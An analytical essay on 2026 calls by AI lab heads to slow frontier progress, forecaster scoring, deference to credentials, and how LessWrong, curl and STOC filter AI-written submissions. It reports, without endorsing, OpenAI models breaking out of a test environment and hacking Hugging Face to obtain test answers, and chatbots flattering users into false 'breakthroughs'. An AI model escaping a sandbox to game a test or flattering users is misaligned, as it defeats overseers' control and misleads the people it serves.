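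### The heads of the laboratories

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic and had signed the July statement, left the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Elon Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis had called the essay's direction correct.

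Amodei (2026) did not see his call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as a vindication of the people who had protested outside AI companies' offices, though it looks like one. He wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now favored slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test.

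Amodei's point about 2023 is reasonable for laboratory research, but it leaves out treaties and inspection methods, which take years to build whatever the models can do. The July statement, which he signed, says that the world has no tools for pacing AI. If governments had started building them in 2023, they might have had some by 2026. The campaigners mostly asked for a halt, not for three years of work on verification, so they can claim only part of this argument.

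The demands still differ a good deal.

| Who asked | What they wanted | For how long, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's letter, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| PauseAI, since 2023 | A treaty halting the most powerful general systems | Until they are safe and under democratic control |
| Trazzi, September 2025 | No new frontier models from DeepMind | If the other leading companies agree |
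| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Signatories left open whether to use them |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower progress, with outside evaluators inside each company | No halt; democracies slow by no more than their lead over China |

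Trazzi's request is closest to what the insiders later said, since he too accepted that no company would stop alone. The largest disagreement is over whether anyone should be building superintelligence at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Soares thought even the employees had been too soft. In his clause-by-clause reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he objected that "security measures" and "oversight" would do nothing against a superintelligence, and proposed that the employees ask for the option "to stop". Mowshowitz agreed with his wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

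### What the change of speaker achieved

Politicians paid more attention once insiders were asking. According to Berkowitz, members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI. Amodei wrote in November that a White House accord had since recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that officials know they can't judge the subject, and that a public signal from credible people makes it politically safer for them to act.

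But the evidence had changed as well as the speakers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the events that preceded the employees' statement. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. The Hugging Face hack became public a week before the statement. Congress might have listened to PauseAI too after these events. Nobody can separate the effect of insiders speaking out from the effect of the events themselves, because they came so close together.

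Critics had told the outsiders that they didn't understand the technology. They couldn't say that to insiders such as OpenAI's chief scientist, so they questioned the signatories' motives instead. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the effort was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

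One answer to Sinofsky's objection is that a company that stops alone loses its lead and changes little. The suspicion about motives is fair and has a precedent, since Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause within weeks of incorporating his own AI company. A sacrifice would be better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which is a sacrifice if that was the real reason.

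A laboratory head can also get away with less argument than a self-taught theorist. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei opens by promising that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job, and that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Becker had made much the same criticism of Yudkowsky, who predicted the opposite.

### Scoring the forecasters

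Credibility can be judged by track record instead of by degrees. When the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts about AI in October 2026, the public and the superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, had made the largest errors, and AI experts had done better.

At first sight this is a win for credentials, since knowing the field beat being good at forecasting in general.

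But any score of this kind is less solid than the number of questions suggests, because the questions are related. If AI advances faster than expected, it does so in mathematics, coding and revenue together, and anyone who habitually says "faster" gets them all right. When n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

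independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about two. A good score from a period of surprisingly fast progress may be closer to one lucky guess than to a long record.

Yudkowsky has one forecast on the same subject that clearly counts in his favour. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in computer science, discussed whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent or more, and Christiano settled on about 8 per cent. In a tournament run the next year by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the chance of a similar outcome at 8.6 per cent on average, and superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, this result should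 double a reader's odds on Yudkowsky's judgment over Christiano's, and multiply the odds on his judgment over the superforecasters' by about seven. Yudkowsky, like the others, still thought the event unlikely.

None of these scores measures how well someone can predict what a superhuman AI would do, which is the question that matters most. That is a different skill from predicting how fast AI will improve. The same institute later checked the tournament's short-term questions and found no clear link between people's accuracy on them and how worried they were about extinction. The Hugging Face hack, in which models broke rules to reach a goal, also does little to decide between Hinton and Yudkowsky. Such incidents are what one would expect if Yudkowsky's theory were right, but someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent would expect them too. The hack should worry people who had thought such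 incidents impossible.

### Should a novice defer to credentials?

The case for deferring to experts is strongest where nobody can test the claim. A novice who can't check a prediction must rely on the argument alone, and clever arguments for false conclusions are common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 self-taught theorists who announce a catastrophe is right, and that a sound argument convinces a novice 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 30 per cent. If she finds the argument convincing, the odds that it is sound rise from 1:999 to 3:999, or about 0.3 per cent. If trained reviewers who are 50 times as likely to approve a sound argument as an unsound one then approve it, the probability rises to about 13 per cent. Their approval raises the probability far more than her own conviction does, and she would be foolish to ignore it.

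People with professional posts also have reputations to lose and colleagues who are eager to find their mistakes. They know how the systems work, so they can rule out many theories immediately.

Nobody holds a credential in predicting whether a system far more intelligent than people would keep to the goals its makers intended. No such system has ever existed. A doctorate in machine learning certifies that someone can build and study today's models, but that skill may not carry over to predicting how a far more intelligent system would behave.

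Credentials don't settle the question either. Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award with LeCun, who thinks the fear of extinction is badly mistaken. A novice who defers to the most eminent scientists still has to choose between them by weighing arguments, interests and track records.

The pool of experts is also a biased sample. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 qualified people, half think advanced AI is too dangerous to build. If a tenth of the worried half and half of the others take jobs at AI companies, those companies will employ 50 worried people and 250 unworried ones. A survey of these staff would find that only 17 per cent thought the work too dangerous, compared with 50 per cent of the whole group. A staff survey would no longer include Coxon after his resignation. The bias is reversed among researchers who chose AI safety as a career because they were already afraid.

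A novice can still use credentials to judge parts of the argument. Trained people can now study whether developers can read a model's goals, how often models deceive their testers and whether a fix holds up in the next version, so she has good reason to prefer their answers on these questions to Yudkowsky's. But trained people's estimates of how likely extinction is range from almost zero to almost certain, so credentials are a poor reason to adopt any one of those figures or to rule out Yudkowsky's.

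## Amateur research and the filters that meet it

Someone without credentials can study today's AI models from home, because anyone can pay for access. Other people can repeat a good experiment without trusting whoever ran it first. But an amateur with a real finding still needs somebody to read it, and the people able to judge such work now receive far more than they can read.

Before chatbots, the quality of the writing helped readers choose which amateur papers to open. A clear paper with equations and references took weeks to write, and few people could produce one without some grasp of the subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of sound amateur papers were well written, but only one in twenty unsound ones were. Good writing then had a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of soundness. If a chatbot can polish every paper, the ratio drops to 1. Chatbots also make unsound papers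 easier to write. If the number of unsound papers grows tenfold, a reader who used to find one sound paper in ten will find one in 91, so she has much less reason to open any given paper, even though the sound one is as good as before.

Forums, software projects and conferences have therefore added other filters, which check who the author is, how much effort went into the work, whether the author understands it, or whether the result is right.

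### First posts on LessWrong

Many amateurs in AI safety first submit their work to LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Its moderators read every newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. They compare a first post to a job application and hold writing about AI to a "particularly high standard".

Since 2023 the moderators have also published what they reject, usually with a reason. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists standard reasons, including muddled reasoning, an opening that hides the main point, and failure to address earlier discussion. The last reason partly tests whether someone belongs, because an outsider can have a sound result without knowing what the forum's members argued about years ago. Authors can appeal privately or complain in an open thread. The moderators admit that they often disagree. LessWrong's guide for new users says they publish rejected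 posts, without usernames, so that others can check their decisions.

In July 2025 the moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were presenting themselves as case studies of an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. According to a colleague's figures, the average was closer to eight a day, up from less than one. Raemon also thought that the team dealt with about 30 new users each morning and rejected probably more than three quarters of them for AI-written "slop". Raemon's numbers are impressions, which Raemon warned might mix up different groups or reflect a backlog.

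Chatbots were sending some of these people to LessWrong. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such a discovery, and all of them suggested the forum. Its numbers are a poor guide to how many people have this experience, because far fewer of them would come to a site that chatbots never recommended.

About eight months later, Raemon reported that posts about awakened chatbots had become rarer and submissions harder to judge. A typical newcomer now described months of experiments with ChatGPT's help, such as disabling part of a model to see how its behaviour changed. The newcomer often admitted having no machine learning expertise but claimed to have made a reasonable effort to check the work. A couple of these posts divided the moderators. An honest amateur would write the same disclaimer, so it no longer helps to distinguish honest amateurs from these newcomers.

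### Checking a discovery at home

Raemon had asked for an article that might talk people out of their delusions. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, posted that July, explains that a chatbot picks up on what kind of conversation its user wants. If someone seems to want to be a great researcher, it plays the great researcher's assistant and praises the idea regardless of its quality. Asking it to be "brutally honest" doesn't help much, because it then criticizes the idea regardless of its quality, which is no more informative.

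The advice to rejected authors is to start again without AI, reduce the idea to a few sentences and show it to other people. For someone writing in a second language, broken English will probably put readers off less than a chatbot's style. But the advice is hard on people who used a chatbot only because their English was poor, since their English has no bearing on whether their idea is right.

In September 2025 a user called eggsyntax published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, which sets out three steps. In the first, the researcher decides how much weight to give a new chatbot's answer, then shows it the work without revealing whose it is. The new chatbot must have no memory of earlier conversations. If its answer is critical, the researcher should not take it back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away. Allan Brooks did roughly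 this, successfully, when he described his discovery to Gemini.

The second step is to state a hypothesis that could turn out false, publish a prediction, and run an experiment to test it. She should wait until after the experiment to write the shortest possible account and ask other people for comments.

One commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that much real science fails this test, because some scientists build instruments or explain existing data, and many leave the experiment to others. Steiner would ask instead whether the researcher knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. The author agreed with most of this but feared that anyone a chatbot had fooled would seize on the exceptions. The second step is too narrow to define science, but it is a sensible way for a stranger to get attention, since a busy reader can check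 in minutes that a published prediction came true.

### Who wrote the words

In 2025, LessWrong also adopted a policy that barred first-time authors from using any AI-written text. Established users who had AI help were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and vouch for everything in the result. A 3,000-word essay would take at least an hour to check, but nobody could tell whether the author had spent that time. The moderators later conceded that the policy had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced mostly consistently on newcomers and "very inconsistently" on everyone else.

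The policy that replaced it in 2026 allows authors on LessWrong to include AI-written text in labelled blocks. They must also label human drafts that AI has substantially rewritten. Software scans the rest of each post and automatically rejects the post if that text looks too much like a chatbot's, even if the author is an established user. A newcomer's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of labelled blocks.

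The moderators justify this by treating a post as testimony. When a reader asks an author why she is so confident of a claim, the answer should not be that a chatbot wrote the sentence and she doesn't really believe it. This argument is strong when someone describes what she saw or thought, such as a user reporting a chatbot's behaviour, but weaker for a proof or a computer experiment, which others can check whatever the author believes.

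Neel Nanda, a well-known AI researcher, said the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He had dictated drafts, asked Gemini to rewrite them in his style, and edited the result. The moderators answered that his posts were fine, that the detector had given them a score of zero, and that authors in his position could ask for permission before publishing. That is reasonable for someone whose judgment they know, but a newcomer who works the same way has no reputation to support the request. One moderator didn't trust authors to judge this for themselves, and added that many experienced users also got it wrong.

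Detectors also make mistakes. In *A Letter to the Editor*, a newcomer called Richard wrote that two commercial detectors had rated three of his papers as 55, 60 and 70 per cent likely to be AI-written. He blamed his formal style and his fondness for dashes. His claim that he wrote the papers unaided is unverified, and LessWrong may use a different detector. He also wrote that independent studies often find that detectors wrongly flag more than 10 per cent of human writing, while detector makers often claim less than 1 per cent.

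Moderators would hardly notice if a detector wrongly rejected 10 per cent of honest posts. Suppose 900 newcomers each submit a post in a month, and chatbots wrote three quarters of the posts. If the detector catches 95 per cent of the AI-written posts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, it rejects 641 AI-written posts and about 23 honest ones. Nearly 97 per cent of its rejections are correct, so anyone who samples them will think the detector excellent, even though it has rejected the posts of one honest newcomer in ten.

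The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for people trying to do good as effectively as possible, uses labels instead. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing, but some who had hardly used AI added needless warnings, while others passed off a chatbot's work as heavily edited. Since July 2026, software has labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and authors can dispute the label. A wrong label loses an honest author some readers, but anyone can still read the post.

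### Bug reports and conference papers

Checking bug reports can overwhelm a software team, even though they should be easier to judge than theories because a bug either exists or it doesn't. This happened to the volunteers behind curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. They began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in April 2019, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). By July 2025, the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was complaining in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that AI-written reports were exhausting the team. Someone had to investigate each one, and most turned out to be nonsense.

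According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg first tried simpler remedies. He added a form on which people had to declare any use of AI. That worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it said the rewards encouraged people to "make up" problems in bad faith, but that it still welcomed valid reports. Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, told etn.se in *cURL removes bug bounties* that ending the rewards was a great idea. Honest outsiders now have to work unpaid, which favours people with time to spare, as it did among Twitter's volunteer auditors.

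A ban on AI would have deprived curl of some useful reports. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. They differed from the bad ones because the flaws were real, which a reporter can confirm before submitting.

Theoretical computer scientists face the same problem with papers. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) describes the experimental rules for the 2027 meeting of STOC, one of their leading conferences. The program committee thought AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

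The limit of five submissions per author did not keep the total down. The two previous conferences had drawn about 800 submissions, and by November 2026 the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, had 1,665. The limit mainly restrains prolific authors, so it does little to reduce the total when many people each send one paper.

The video is the more interesting requirement because it tests understanding regardless of who wrote the paper. An amateur who has worked on a problem for years should be able to explain it, while someone who pasted in a chatbot's proof may struggle. The test is imperfect because people can read a chatbot's script aloud, and a nervous speaker may badly explain work they understand well. Live questions would make faking harder but would take far more of the reviewers' time. Watching all 1,665 videos once would take about 278 hours if each lasted ten minutes.

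| Filter | What it mainly tests | Cost to an honest outsider |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong's review of first posts | Reasoning, and knowledge of the forum's earlier debates | Background reading before posting |
| A minute for every 50 words | Effort | Time that nobody can confirm she spent |
| Automatic detection of AI text | Who wrote the words | Possible rejection for a formal style or for help with English |
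| curl's form about AI use | Honesty | Little, though people who lie gain an advantage |
| Ending curl's rewards | Motive | Unpaid work |
| STOC's limit of five papers | Nothing about the paper; it rations reviewers' time | Almost nothing |
| STOC's public, named submissions | Identity and willingness to risk a reputation | No anonymity, and mistakes that everyone can see |
| STOC's video | Understanding | A disadvantage for poor speakers |
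| A published prediction and an experiment | The result | Weeks of work and sometimes money |

### A rejected author's case

In *Evaluate the Work*, Mantooth (2026) objects to how institutions treat people like him. He describes himself as a consumer with no degree who documented a serious failure in a major AI product and reported it to the manufacturer in May 2025. He published the essay under the name of the Recursion Institute. Its argument can be right or wrong whether or not he found the failure he describes.

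Mantooth's best point is that consumers will usually be the first to see new faults in consumer products. There are only a few thousand researchers, and they don't spend hundreds of hours chatting with a product that remembers them. But support desks, journalists and academics all look first at who is reporting. Mantooth accepts that most extraordinary claims from strangers are wrong and that institutions need filters. He proposes to tell a fair filter from prejudice by whether the sceptic eventually looks at checkable evidence when someone offers it.

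That is a good test, and several of the filters above would fail it. Mantooth wrote his report to the manufacturer "substantially in the product's own words", so a detector might have rejected it before anyone read it. "Recursive" is also on eggsyntax's list of words that often appear in false breakthroughs. Both features are reasonable grounds for doubting a theory, but they are weak evidence about whether a transcript is genuine.

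He also describes an experiment in which he gave the same documents to fresh copies of an AI model under different names. When he presented himself as the uncredentialed consumer who had lived through the events, the model questioned his credibility and speculated about his mental state. When he posed as a credentialed researcher assessing someone else's material, it engaged with the documents. He concludes that the only difference was who the model believed was presenting them.

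By Mantooth's own description, however, both the speaker's credentials and whether the work was the speaker's own changed. Whose work it is can affect the reply by itself. Eggsyntax tells people not to reveal that the work is theirs because chatbots tend to praise a user's own work, which is the opposite of what Mantooth reports. Separating the two explanations would take four versions of the request, one for each combination of credentials and ownership, each repeated many times. The essay doesn't say how many trials were run. Even if credentials were the cause, the friendlier reply would not necessarily be fairer, because a model that responds more warmly when someone claims a doctorate may be giving that person a credibility excess.

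The essay is weaker on what Mantooth's evidence shows. Verified emails and notarised papers can show that a document is authentic and when it existed, but not that its contents are true. Mantooth complains that critics dispute whether the company "acknowledged" a new class of behaviour, but his case relies on that acknowledgment, so they are right to ask what the company wrote. He also points out that nobody has refuted him in a year. Most unsolicited papers get no reply, whether they are sound or not, so the silence is almost no evidence for his claims.

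Mantooth wants the manufacturer to bear the burden of proof. He is largely right about the narrow claim that a product produced certain replies, since the company has the records and can explain them. But he also offers a taxonomy and a protocol for fixing the problem, which are research. Anyone who proposes a new category of behaviour has to show that it is new and that other people can find it, and can't treat the company's silence as proof of either.

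Checkable evidence can also take a lot of work to check, as the length of Brooks's conversation showed. An outsider can reduce that work by sending the one page that best shows the fault, with the date and enough context to test it, and offering the rest on request. If the reader still won't look, Mantooth's suspicion of prejudice becomes much more plausible.

### Two outsiders who found readers

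Samuel Paech, an independent researcher, built a test for delusional conversations on his own before co-writing the Stanford-led study of 19 people's chat logs. The test put AI models through simulated conversations and used another model to score their replies in nine categories of behaviour. He released it on a blog and in a public code repository. Moore and colleagues later cited it in their work on delusions, noting his finding that every model tested reinforced them. They also report that another team reused Paech's conversations to compare the ChatGPT website with the version programmers use.

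Professional researchers adopted the test but also criticized it. Moore and colleagues called its categories "ad-hoc" and noted that its conversations were simulated, which was a reason to build a test from real ones. Because other people could run Paech's test and find its faults, they did not need to decide first whether he was credible, but a theory that exists only as a long essay can't be checked that way.

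Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* is a different kind of amateur research, based on large numbers of public posts, mainly on Reddit, by people who believed their chatbots had awakened. Lopez described a loose movement, known as spiralism, in which chatbots wrote mystical texts about spirals and recursion and users spread them, sometimes to get other people's chatbots to take on the same persona. Journalists covering spiralism later drew on her account. LessWrong's moderators were rejecting much the same kind of text from newcomers, but Lopez studied it and did not ask readers to believe it.

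Anyone can look up such posts, so the claim that the pattern exists doesn't depend on trusting Lopez. Her suggestion that the personas promote interests of their own is much harder to establish. One commenter proposed that a chatbot playing a character only has to hold its user's attention, and that its strangest replies then end up online, where they can influence later models. Both explanations predict the same posts, so collecting more posts would not show which is right.

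In both cases, the author gave readers something public to inspect and wrote about a problem that specialists had already begun to worry about, which suggests that these things help amateur work find readers. The two cases don't show that good amateur work usually finds readers, because equally good work that everyone ignored would be missing from any such list.

### How well insiders judge ideas

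Even readers who ignored names and style would still have to recognise a good idea. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experts had labelled to show which was better. They estimated that humans would agree with the experts' labels 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best AI model agreed 60 per cent of the time, which is about the most that luck could easily produce with 92 pairs. When Sarah Wang reran the test that November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A new chatbot's opinion on whether an idea is important is therefore weak evidence, though the chatbot may still catch plain errors.

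The human readers' 77 per cent is respectable but leaves a lot of room for mistakes. Suppose one submission in 50 is worth publishing, and a reader recognises both good and bad ones 77 per cent of the time. Her approval has a likelihood ratio of 77/23, or about 3.3, and raises the chance that a submission is good from 2 per cent to only 6 per cent. If a second reader independently approves it too, the chance is 19 per cent. This calculation probably makes screening look harder than it is, because many bad submissions are much worse than the weaker of two serious proposals. It may be about right for the careful-looking experiments that divided LessWrong's moderators. Readers who agree with experts can also be wrong, and experts are most likely to share a mistake about an unusual idea from outside the field.

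A wrongly accepted paper wastes readers' time, and a bogus bug report can keep a volunteer from fixing a real flaw. A wrongly rejected one costs its author a hearing and may cost everyone else a discovery. Reading a submission is worthwhile if

chance that it is good × value of a good one > cost of reading it

Suppose a good paper is worth 40 hours of a reader's time and takes one hour to read. She should read every paper if one in ten is good, but none if only one in 91 is, in which case every honest outsider goes unread. A crude filter that removes 90 per cent of the bad papers and, unfairly, 30 per cent of the good ones would raise the share of good papers from one in 91 to about one in 14, making them worth reading again. Seven in ten honest outsiders would then get a reader they would not otherwise have had, while the other three would be wrongly rejected.

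That is a real defence of imperfect filters, but it depends on knowing how many good papers they remove, and few organisations know this. Readers soon complain about bad posts that get through, but they rarely see the good ones that are rejected. Moderators could estimate how many good posts they reject by having someone carefully read a random sample of rejections. Even if a sample of 100 contained no good posts, the true share could still be as high as 3 per cent, or about 20 good posts a month at the rate LessWrong rejected posts in 2025. LessWrong publishes its rejections, so an outsider could do this check.
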